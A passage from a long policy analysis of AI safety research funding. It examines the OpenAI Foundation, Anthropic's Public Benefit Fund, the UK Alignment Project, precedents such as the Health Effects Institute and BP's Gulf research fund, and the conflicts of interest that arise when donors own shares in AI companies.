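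The Foundation has decent reasons to start slowly. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and in September it still had no chief executive. If its staff had to give away $6.5 billion in the first year, they would probably waste a good deal of it. The sum would overwhelm the AI safety field, since it is more than four times what the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected from all ten of its philanthropic funders in 2026.

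The wealth is also in shares of a company that was still preparing to go public, so the Foundation can't spend it without finding buyers. To pay out 5% of its stake each year, it would have to sell about 1.3% of the company annually (5% of 26%). It could sell ordinary shares for years and still choose the company's board, because under the California memorandum its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares and doesn't depend on the 26%. It would, however, miss any later rise in the price of the shares it sold.

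### The safety researchers it pays

Very little of the money that the Foundation has publicly accounted for went to AI safety research. According to Observer, in 2024 it gave $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute then ran, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley for research on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The grant to the AI Safety Fund is a little surprising because OpenAI's charity helped keep a promise the company had made to the White House.

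Not For Private Gain raised a similar concern about a national programme to help American workers adapt to AI, which the Foundation joined as a founding partner in June 2026. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying their share from company funds. When a charity pays for something its company would have paid for anyway, the company saves the money and the public gains nothing.

In 2026 the Foundation began a much larger programme called AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads it. The programme covers defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for important institutions that cannot afford it, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba said the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme.

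Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the alignment problem, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as one part of a larger task, though he still calls it critical. Under model safety, he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and further research on alignment. The list is to his credit, since an independent evaluator could embarrass OpenAI. But he gives no budget for any of the four areas, so model safety could get most of the $130 million or hardly any of it.

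He also does not name any grantees or explain how the programme chose them. He promised details soon, but months later, none of the ten most recent headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page, which run past the start of October, announced them. The Foundation has published such a list for its community grants. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 nonprofits that shared $50 million in the second round. Until the Foundation does the same for AI resilience, nobody outside can check whether the money avoids subjects that are awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI's much smaller gift to the Alignment Project, which left the choice of projects to a British government institute, is easier to assess.

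The public record shows who holds several of the control points. Zaremba, a founder of OpenAI, runs the AI safety programme, which sets the topics, and a board that mostly overlaps with OpenAI's is responsible for the whole Foundation. Other programme heads come from outside OpenAI. Jacob Trefethen, for example, who leads the work on disease, spent years at Coefficient Giving. The Foundation could have hired from outside for AI safety too, but it would have gone without Zaremba's knowledge of how OpenAI builds its models.

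### The coalition and the health insurers

Organised opposition began after OpenAI explored loosening the nonprofit's control. More than 60 organisations, including charities, labour groups and foundations, formed a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. They wanted the assets OpenAI had built up as a charity to remain in public service under independent governance. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect those assets. According to OpenAI's reply, the petition mainly argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and broken the conditions of its tax exemption, and that the state should impose sweeping remedies.

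The coalition's model was the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. The state let them become for-profit companies only after they permanently set aside their charitable assets for the public. Those deals created the California Endowment, the California Wellness Foundation and the California Health Care Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Each foundation had a board separate from the company whose assets funded it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, draws from those deals the principle that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, not to its founders or executives.

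By the standard of that model, the coalition got about half of what it wanted. The assets stayed with a charity, which has a stake of known size and kept control of the company. Delaware credits its own attorney general and California's with prompting OpenAI's change of course, so it is hard to judge how much the coalition contributed. The coalition did not get the independent governance it wanted, and the Foundation did not agree to a minimum payout. The coalition now wants the Foundation to sell some of its OpenAI shares and buy other assets in case AI valuations collapse. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned separately, reached a similarly mixed verdict in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), calling the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

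The insurers are an imperfect precedent, because nobody needed the new health foundations to restrain them. Many of OpenAI's critics do want its charity to restrain the company, and a charity that cut all its ties to OpenAI would lose the power to stop a dangerous release. But the more firmly the Foundation governs OpenAI, the less it resembles a separate funder. It could resolve this conflict by separating governance from funding. The present board could keep the Class N shares and the safety committee, and give ordinary shares or cash to a new charity whose directors have no connection with OpenAI. The safety research money would then be held independently, as the insurers' wealth was in California, and the Foundation would keep all its authority over models.

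OpenAI's advisers partly agreed with this view. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission on its giving, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment who had worked on one of the insurer conversions. The commission asked for more transparency and a clearer separation between the charity's mission and the company's commercial needs. Its advice was not binding, and it disbanded after reporting.

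### Shared fortunes

OpenAI defends the close tie as the source of the Foundation's wealth. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, wrote that "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company," the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can give. He has been right so far. If the Foundation had sold all its shares in October 2025, it would have missed a gain of tens of billions of dollars by September 2026, which is more than all AI safety funders combined have ever spent.

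The Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value. This does little harm to Alzheimer's research, which will not affect that value, but findings from AI safety research can lower it. If a grantee discovered a flaw that delayed OpenAI's next model, and the company lost 1% of its value, the Foundation would lose $2 billion on a stake of $200 billion, twice what it planned to give away in a year. This gives the Foundation an incentive to avoid funding such work. The warrant adds to that incentive because its main reward comes only if the share price rises more than tenfold. No public evidence suggests that anyone at the Foundation has turned down a proposal for this reason, but a separate funder with diversified investments would not face the temptation.

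The money is also unreliable because the Foundation's finances are tied to those of AI developers. If confidence in AI companies collapsed, the Foundation's assets and the developers' own research budgets would shrink together, and outside researchers might lose both sources of funding.

The Chronicle reports that some observers compare the OpenAI Foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, often called the world's richest charity. The Danish foundation controls the maker of some of the best-known diabetes and weight-loss drugs and uses its ownership stake to fund scientific research and global health programmes. Foundations that control large companies are more common in Europe than in the United States, so OpenAI's arrangement is less unusual than it looks to Americans.

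Critics of the comparison say the Danish foundation has a record of openness, makes large and predictable yearly grants, and has a fully independent board. However, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the foundation and once ran the drug company, also became chairman of the company's board in November 2025. Both foundations therefore overlap with their companies, though one shared chairman is much less overlap than nine shared directors. The difference in giving is clearer, because the OpenAI Foundation has no comparable history and has announced no yearly target beyond its first $1 billion.

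The comparison has a bigger weakness for AI safety research. A drug company must satisfy regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it, so patients do not depend on the owner's charitable grants to uncover side effects. AI has no equivalent approval system, and outside safety researchers do some of the checking. The Danish model therefore offers some reassurance about the OpenAI Foundation as a funder of general science, but much less about it as a funder of research into OpenAI's own products.

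### Small grants and subpoenas

Late in 2025 OpenAI also offered $2 million for research on the harms of AI. Some observers welcomed it, while others called it "grantwashing". These critics argued that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest, discourage independent inquiry and leave the largest risks unaddressed. The programme was new, so they had no results to support their predictions. Part of their argument is doubtful, since $2 million is too little to control a field that receives hundreds of millions from other donors. But it could matter in a small specialty, where a few grants may reach most of the people qualified to criticise the company.

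A year later OpenAI committed another $2 million to a research network on AI and children. The teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms protect the results once a study is under way, but a researcher whose first result is unwelcome could still be denied a second grant.

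OpenAI's treatment of its critics may influence researchers more than the wording of its grants does. During Musk's lawsuit, it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation and other members of EyesOnOpenAI, demanding internal messages about their organising and funding. It was looking for links to Musk, who was seeking $134 billion in damages. In the May 2025 letter, OpenAI had accused Musk and other opponents of sponsoring "a false narrative" for commercial gain. A company facing a claim of that size has some reason to ask whether its accuser is funding a campaign against it. But the nonprofits saw the subpoenas as intimidation, and Ross, who had advised OpenAI on its giving, called them "distressing".

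PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to the coalition but still received $450,000 in the first community round. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would keep pressing the Foundation to give more. This is good evidence that criticism does not automatically disqualify an applicant. It is weaker evidence about AI safety grants, because PICO does not test OpenAI's models and the Foundation made the grant when it had good reason to want support from California's nonprofits.

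### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*). Anthropic will wholly own the fund, a limited liability company. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline that the company has not yet disclosed. Anthropic says the fund, pledges by the founders and a scheme that matches staff donations will together commit about 20% of its shares to public purposes.

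The extra shares would make the fund grow faster than the company. If the baseline were an illustrative $1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion. If Anthropic's value then rose 50% to $1.5 trillion and the board added the full 2%, the fund would hold 7%, worth $105 billion, more than double its original value.

But the board does not have to add anything, so it has much the same hold over the Public Benefit Fund as the donor has over the invented Alder Fund. If the Public Benefit Fund's staff had just paid for research that hurt Anthropic's sales, they would know that the company's board was about to decide whether to give the fund billions of dollars in new shares.

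The legal form matters more than the percentages. The OpenAI Foundation is at least a charity, so its directors owe duties to its mission and attorneys general can demand answers. Anthropic's fund will be a subsidiary, and its owner can normally choose its managers, rewrite its purpose or close it, unless the owner has signed away those powers. Anthropic may sign them away, since it has promised to publish the fund's governance and structure in the coming months. It has already ruled out using the fund's shares to pay for lobbying or political donations, in the United States or abroad. A similar written promise could prevent the company from controlling appointments and the choice of grantees.

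Anthropic gave three examples of what the fund might support: donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help with the effects of AI on jobs. It did not mention safety research, although the first category is broad enough to include a safety laboratory. The omission is curious for a developer that devoted about 80 pages of its share prospectus to risks and has warned that AI could endanger humanity.

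## Company money in a separately governed fund

Anthropic has not yet published how much say it will keep over its Public Benefit Fund. Other funds have taken company money but used firewalls and pooling to keep the companies out of most decisions. In a pooled fund, several donors pay into a single budget, so no project belongs to any one of them.

Pooling donations discourages a donor from acting against research it dislikes. Suppose ten donors each put $1 million a year into a fund, and one of them objects to a $500,000 study. That donor contributed only $50,000 of the study's money and can withdraw it only by leaving the fund, which would probably make outsiders ask why. But pooling gives little protection to a study that all ten donors dislike.

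### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had passed £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funders and two venture capital funds. AISI's announcement gives no figure for any company except OpenAI, so outsiders cannot work out the developers' combined share.

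AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers are ultimately responsible for the fund. No developer can appoint or dismiss AISI's staff. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's gift, but applicants deal with the government.

Some of the seven experts AISI lists as guiding the fund's direction and research focus have ties to AI developers. Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, though AISI describes him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. His job at the Foundation is to restrain OpenAI, but a fund that takes OpenAI's money should still mention the connection beside his name.

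Advice on direction is separate from the choice of projects. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI staff known as research sponsors judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and team strength, and shortlisted 101. A sponsor then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget. The sponsors had no vote after that. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, which AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains as a way to avoid "advocacy bias". A selection board made the final decisions and awarded grants to 60 projects, about 7% of the applications.

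Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is one of the seven advisers, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is one of the 60 grantees. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. Its announcement of the grants describes LawZero's project at length and names Bengio as LawZero's founder, but does not mention that he is an adviser or how the reviewers handled the conflict. LawZero may well have deserved the money, but a fund with a strict policy would still publish which people recused themselves.

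### OpenAI's promise and the rule on scoring

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's gift did not influence selection, and the timing makes this easy to believe. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced the gift, so the topics were already fixed and the proposals written. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, had publicly appealed for more money after the first review. He said that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short.

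OpenAI's money therefore mostly moved the line between success and failure further down an existing list. A rough estimate of how far:

- £27 million ÷ 60 projects = £450,000 per project
- £5.6 million ÷ £450,000 = about 12 projects

A donor who gives after a call for proposals has closed cannot shape that call. This safeguard is useful but works for only one round, because by the next one everyone involved knows who the donors are.

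OpenAI promised not to influence the existing process, but that process allowed funders to score applications. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already funders when AISI published that rule. No public evidence suggests that any company used this right, and OpenAI may have meant that it would not. The promise would be stronger if AISI removed the rule for companies or published a list of the funders that had scored applications.

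By the same rule, the Alignment Project is less of a pooled fund than it appears. Grantees sign an agreement with "the funder(s)", and some backers accept applications from businesses while others do not. Some grants may therefore come from a particular donor rather than a common pool. The more control a donor has over which projects its contribution supports, the less that contribution protects projects the donor doesn't like.

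Freedom to publish also depends on the donor. When asked whether publications would need approval, AISI said any restrictions would be decided case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project. It advised applicants to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. This is partly because the coalition includes venture capital, and investors in a start-up may want to keep its methods secret. But a university researcher can't be sure of her rights until she sees the contract, which AISI says is typically not negotiable. The terms on intellectual property are generous. Grantees own what they create, and the Alignment Project receives a free licence to use it and pass it on, which could help a good safety method reach several developers.

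AISI still controls the money after it awards a grant. It pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and the funders can end a grant if the project cannot be completed. These are ordinary precautions with public money, but they are harder on a small nonprofit than on a university, because the nonprofit must pay salaries before the grant money arrives. They also mean that grantees need the funder's approval every few weeks.

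### What a government owner adds

The Alignment Project paid for kinds of work that the AI Safety Fund's second-round rules had largely excluded. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the training of models more predictable. Neither project needs to start with the newest commercial model. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund had complained that company money neglects theory, but here a fund with a different owner spent company money on it. The comparison with the AI Safety Fund isn't clean, because AISI's fund was larger and started two years later, and OpenAI said it wanted to support this sort of exploratory research.

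Public ownership also gives a fund some legitimacy that a trade association cannot. Ministers answer to Parliament, and a developer that dislikes a grant cannot buy the department. But the government has its own reasons to want developers to succeed. At the launch in 2025, the UK government said that solving alignment would remove a barrier to the adoption of AI and maintain Britain's competitive edge. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said people must trust AI before the country can unlock its full power, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A minister with that aim will readily fund research that makes AI more trustworthy, but will be harder to persuade to fund research that gives people reason to trust it less.

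AISI's other work gives it reasons to stay on good terms with developers. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, on the fund's website, advertises the institute's "priority access to top models" and its senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI has also signed a new research agreement expanding its partnership with Google DeepMind. The British plan of October 2026 strengthens these reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project.

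Suppose a university asks the Alignment Project for £400,000 to show that one developer's safety method fails. The developer can't veto the grant, but the officials who must approve it may know that their colleagues need the same company's next model for testing within days. Rules that keep donors out of a fund's grant decisions don't cover the donors' other dealings with the fund's owner. AISI could reduce the problem by letting an outside body, such as a national research council, decide on proposals that directly concern a donor's products.

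The relationship helps the fund too, because AISI gets much of the expertise that supporters of developer-linked funds value, without giving a company a seat on the selection board.

### The missing second round

When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it promised that applications for another round would open that summer. A March copy of AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said they would. By August, applications were still closed, and AISI's website said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

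AISI gave no reason on the page. By then, several people who had run the fund had left or were leaving to start Resolution, a nonprofit that will do its own research on the theory of alignment. They included Irving, who became its chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours. Nothing published links their departure to the missing round, but losing senior staff probably made it harder to review another 800 applications.

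Resolution's founders considered joining a developer, which would have solved their problems with model access and security. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* gives two reasons for staying outside. If the founders find only evidence that alignment is very difficult, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think that safety teams inside developers have settled on too few approaches and that newcomers would drift towards the same urgent work. Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, several times the budget of the fund its founders used to run.

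The fund's owner changed its plans for the second round, and as far as public documents show, no company stopped it. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal lost her chance just as if a donor had pulled out, and the firewall against donors could not prevent that. AISI had made no binding commitment to a second round. Multi-year funding would have protected applicants better than any rule about who scores applications.

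### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has lasted much longer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry founded it in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution. A car maker's study that found exhaust harmless would not have persuaded a regulator, and car makers suspected the regulator of using its studies to justify rules it had already chosen. The two sides therefore agreed to share the cost of research that neither would control.

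HEI is an independent nonprofit corporation. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor President Nixon had dismissed during the Watergate scandal, so he had a public record of resisting the people who appointed him. The current chairman is Richard Meserve. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 vehicle and engine companies among the sponsors.

Two committees of scientists divide the main decisions. The Research Committee develops the research programme, chooses studies and oversees them. The Review Committee, which has no part in choosing studies, examines the final reports and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with each one. The separation matters because people who have chosen a study and overseen it for years want it to have been a good choice. HEI publishes the results whether or not they suit a sponsor.

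The extra review is not very expensive. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent about $400,000 reviewing studies and $4.8 million on the studies themselves, or roughly 8 cents on review for every dollar of research.

HEI's hardest test began with the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities. The study reported in 1993 that the death rate was about 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA used this study and a larger one, based on American Cancer Society data, to set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the findings and wanted to see the data, which contained private medical information.

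HEI arranged for an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, to examine both studies under conditions that protected the participants' privacy. The team checked the data against original records and repeated the published calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and looked for explanations that the first researchers might have missed. The results, which HEI published in 2000, confirmed the original findings. This strengthened the case for rules that would cost HEI's industrial sponsors money, but the vehicle makers continued to fund it.

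This is good evidence that HEI could withstand pressure from industry, but weaker evidence that it could withstand pressure from the EPA, because the EPA wanted the result it got. HEI does, however, also fund studies of whether regulators' policies worked, which could embarrass the regulators. In one recent study, Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and colleagues found that local measures against traffic congestion had done little to prevent adverse birth outcomes, while national limits on exhaust emissions had probably helped.

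HEI's impartiality depends largely on its donors' opposing interests. If it shaded its results towards the car makers, the EPA would have grounds to leave, and the car makers would have the same grounds if it favoured the EPA. The Alignment Project has a broad mix of donors, but their interests conflict less, since the companies and the British government both hope that AI will spread. An AI fund that copied HEI more closely might take half its money from developers and half from bodies that lose when AI fails, such as insurers or the agencies that would have to clean up after an accident.

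HEI's independence is weaker in its energy programme, which studies pollution from oil and gas production. Its peer reviewers in 2025 included employees of ExxonMobil's biomedical division and the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association. Both organisations help fund HEI. The criteria Cohen and colleagues proposed for tobacco research would forbid this. HEI's list of reviewers for vehicle pollution and health includes no employees of vehicle makers. Industry reviewers can catch technical mistakes about how wells operate, but readers who learn who the reviewers were will trust the energy reports a little less.

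### HEI's dependence on the government

HEI says on its sponsors page that it typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry, but the funding shown in its latest accounts is more complicated.

| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
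| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Everything else | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

EPA grants for the original programme fell by almost half, and in the second year industry gave more than twice the amount of those grants. Some of the industry money may have come from oil companies for other work, so the vehicle makers' lead over the EPA could be smaller. The fall may also be temporary, because HEI's accounts record a grant as income over time and the year ended as one five-year research plan gave way to another. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists an EPA grant towards the 2025 to 2030 plan.

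The EPA more than made up for the fall by paying for energy research. It supplied 56% of HEI's income in total, so HEI now depends more on the EPA than on all its companies together. A hostile EPA administrator could do far more damage than one company leaving. If the 19 vehicle and engine firms supplied all the industry money in equal amounts, one departure would cost HEI about $276,000, or 2% of its income.

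HEI has small reserves. It spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million. Donors had restricted most of that to particular purposes, and the unrestricted $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of spending. Even with five-year agreements, HEI's staff have to think about the next agreement while they finish work under the current one.

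### The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

BP made a much larger commitment in May 2010, while oil was still leaking from its damaged well in the Gulf of Mexico. It promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill. BP was the only donor, so pooling could not offer any protection. The fixed sum provided some of the same protection, because BP had promised the tenth year's money before it saw the first year's results.

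BP first planned to let a panel of independent scientists choose the research. The governors of the Gulf states objected because the plan gave them no formal role in studying damage to their own coasts. In June the White House said that BP would work with the governors on the programme, and new awards stalled for months while the two sides negotiated. BP eventually agreed to share control with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, and they signed the governing contract in March 2011.

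The contract created a research board of 20 scientists, half appointed by BP and half by the alliance. Rita Colwell, a microbiologist and former head of the US National Science Foundation, chaired it. If the board decided by simple majority, BP's ten appointees would need at least one vote from the other side to pass anything, but together they could block any proposal. If an AI developer appointed half of a fund's board, the fund would be developer-linked, however distinguished the appointees were.

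The board chose projects through open competitions and outside peer review. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to make their data public. These rules mattered because in the summer of 2010 BP's lawyers had offered Gulf scientists consulting contracts that barred them from publishing for up to three years. The company was preparing to defend itself in court, where a scientist's data could raise or lower the damages it would owe. BP took both approaches because it needed confidential experts for the lawsuits and public research that people would believe.

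The governors, however, made local benefit one of the purposes of the fund. Research money pays for ships, laboratories and jobs, and local scientists know the marshes and fisheries. Institutions in Gulf states led all eight of the large research groups that the board selected in 2011. Those states have strong marine science departments, so an open contest without the governors might have produced a similar list. But with local benefit as a stated purpose, a better-qualified team from outside the region, in Oregon for example, had reason to wonder about its chances.

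A similar bargain could happen in AI. A government that hosts a fund may want the grants to go to its own universities, or to start-ups that might stay in the country. The Alignment Project, however, accepted applicants from anywhere, and its first grants went to recipients in eight countries.

The research initiative ended in 2020, as planned, after ten years. It never had to ask BP for a second gift, which probably helped its researchers publish findings awkward for BP. But a fund with a fixed end date cannot keep studying a problem that outlasts it, and some effects of oil on deep-sea life may take decades to appear.

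### Firewalls under pressure

Written rights to publish were the most reliable safeguard. HEI released a result that hurt its industrial sponsors, and researchers funded by BP published on the spill while BP was disputing the damages. In both cases, a company would have had to break a public agreement to stop publication. The Alignment Project's case-by-case rule offers less protection because a donor could ask for a restriction before the grant begins, when the applicant is most eager to please and nobody outside would hear about the request.

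Publication rules cannot protect researchers from subpoenas. In 2012 BP used one to obtain more than 3,000 private emails from two scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped to estimate how much oil had escaped. Their work was for the government, so the research initiative's rules did not apply, but a grant contract could not have prevented the court order anyway, nor could one have prevented OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits. An AI safety fund might usefully set aside money for grantees' legal costs, since a small university group could otherwise decide to avoid a sensitive study.

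Divided appointments are harder to judge. BP's ten seats did not stop the board from supporting critical research, but BP chose respected scientists and did not try to use its seats as a veto in any dispute that became public. Another company could appoint ten loyal employees under the same rule. HEI's separate committees depend less on any one sponsor's character, because nobody who picks a study also judges its results.

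OpenAI's promise to the Alignment Project so far depends almost entirely on goodwill. The company made it after the proposals had been submitted, and none of the first 60 grants has yet produced a public finding that would test it. The promise would be tested if a grantee showed that OpenAI's main alignment method fails and AISI then asked OpenAI for another £5.6 million.

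## Separate funds whose donors own shares in AI companies

A fund can refuse every gift from AI developers and still depend on their success, because its donors may own shares in them. No developer owns or runs Coefficient Giving, but the foundation that most often pays for its grants appears to hold Anthropic shares worth billions of dollars. Firewalls do little about this, because even when they keep a donor from choosing grantees, the fund's staff still know that their future budget rises and falls with the share price.

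### From Anthropic shares to a research grant

Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic to his charity, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, which gives an upper limit:

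- 0.8% × $965 billion = $7.7 billion

Moskovitz says the Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation", which most likely means Good Ventures. The foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't show whether this is right. It reports $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of public stocks, but it groups private investments into general categories and does not name Anthropic.

Good Ventures' *Governance* lists a board of three: Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The foundation has no staff. Coefficient Giving's employees investigate and recommend grants, and another legal entity pays. Coefficient says these payers include Good Ventures, donor-advised funds (accounts that let donors give money to charity first and suggest recipients later) and a public charity. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, written before the organisation changed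 its name to Coefficient in November 2025, said that Tuna and Moskovitz accounted for most of its grantmaking and also covered its running costs. Coefficient is therefore legally separate from Good Ventures but would struggle to survive without Tuna and Moskovitz, much as the hypothetical Alder Fund would without its single donor.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. None of that money had to come from selling Anthropic shares. Good Ventures can keep the shares, pay for grants out of its other assets, and still give more because it has become richer on paper.

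Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also led Anthropic's first major funding round, which valued the company at $550 million before the new investment, according to the EA Crux Project, a wiki. Anthropic's valuation has since risen about 1,750-fold, although later share issues will have diluted early investors' stakes. The fund made about $34 million in grants in 2025, according to the same wiki. The fund's exposure to Anthropic depends on how many shares Tallinn has kept and how much of his giving they support.

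Anthropic's founders and employees may soon become much larger donors. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees also plan to give (Fortune, 2026). Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which leaves roughly $200 billion for the Anthropic group. If that group gave away 10% a year, the rate Ransohoff assumed, and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1 billion a year. That is two-thirds of the philanthropic funding forecast for 2026 in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

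Some of this money will probably go through existing funds. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and says it will likely be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Coefficient would then have more donors, which normally makes a fund harder to control, but many of them would own shares in the same company, Anthropic.

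### When the shares fall

Suppose a fund has $10 billion, with 60% of it in AI shares, and those shares lose half their value:

- Before: $6 billion in AI shares + $4 billion in other assets = $10 billion
- After: $3 billion in AI shares + $4 billion in other assets = $7 billion

The fund has lost 30% of its value. If it gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual grants fall from $500 million to $350 million. A laboratory that gets 40% of its income from the fund would lose 12% of its budget (40% of 30%) if the fund cut every grant equally.

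Such a fall could happen if an AI system did serious damage and investors sold their shares. Researchers would then have less money when there was more to investigate. The Next Web describes outside scrutiny of AI as a derivative of AI companies' share prices for this reason. But the shares could also fall because AI turned out to be less useful than investors hoped, and then the need for safety research might shrink too. The fund could protect its grantees for a while by spending more of its capital. Keeping grants at $500 million a year would take about 7% of the remaining $7 billion annually.

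One argument for holding the shares is that they should rise in value if AI advances faster than most people expect, so the fund will have the most money when new dangers are appearing fastest. This suits a fund focused on the risks of rapid progress, but not one focused on a sudden disaster that would also ruin the companies.

AI safety researchers have already seen one donor collapse. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and money from FTX supported a grant-maker called the Future Fund. After FTX failed in 2022, some Future Fund grantees had to return money. FTX's Anthropic stake was later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that grantees would not have to return gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic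 shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A laboratory waiting for its next grant would still have no protection.

### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and suggested METR for the job. On 14 September Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, called for Congress to investigate. His post drew nearly 5 million views.

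Bass argued that Good Ventures held most of its portfolio, more than $7.7 billion, in Anthropic stock. He said it was also the main funder of a network of organisations that included METR's backers. If Anthropic failed, he wrote, many of those backers would fail too, so METR could not judge the company impartially and "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He also said the same money funded alarming journalism about AI, which increased the demand for evaluators.

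The accusation combines three claims: that Anthropic pays METR, that the money influences METR's findings, and that METR's funders benefit when Anthropic does well. The evidence for each is different.

METR's published policy contradicts the claim that AI companies pay it directly. METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use, which saves it money and which a company could withdraw. Before METR banned donations from these employees, its founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to them as long as they excluded senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

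The current ban covers gifts that employees make or direct. It may not cover money that an Anthropic engineer gives to a pooled fund whose staff later decide to grant it to METR.

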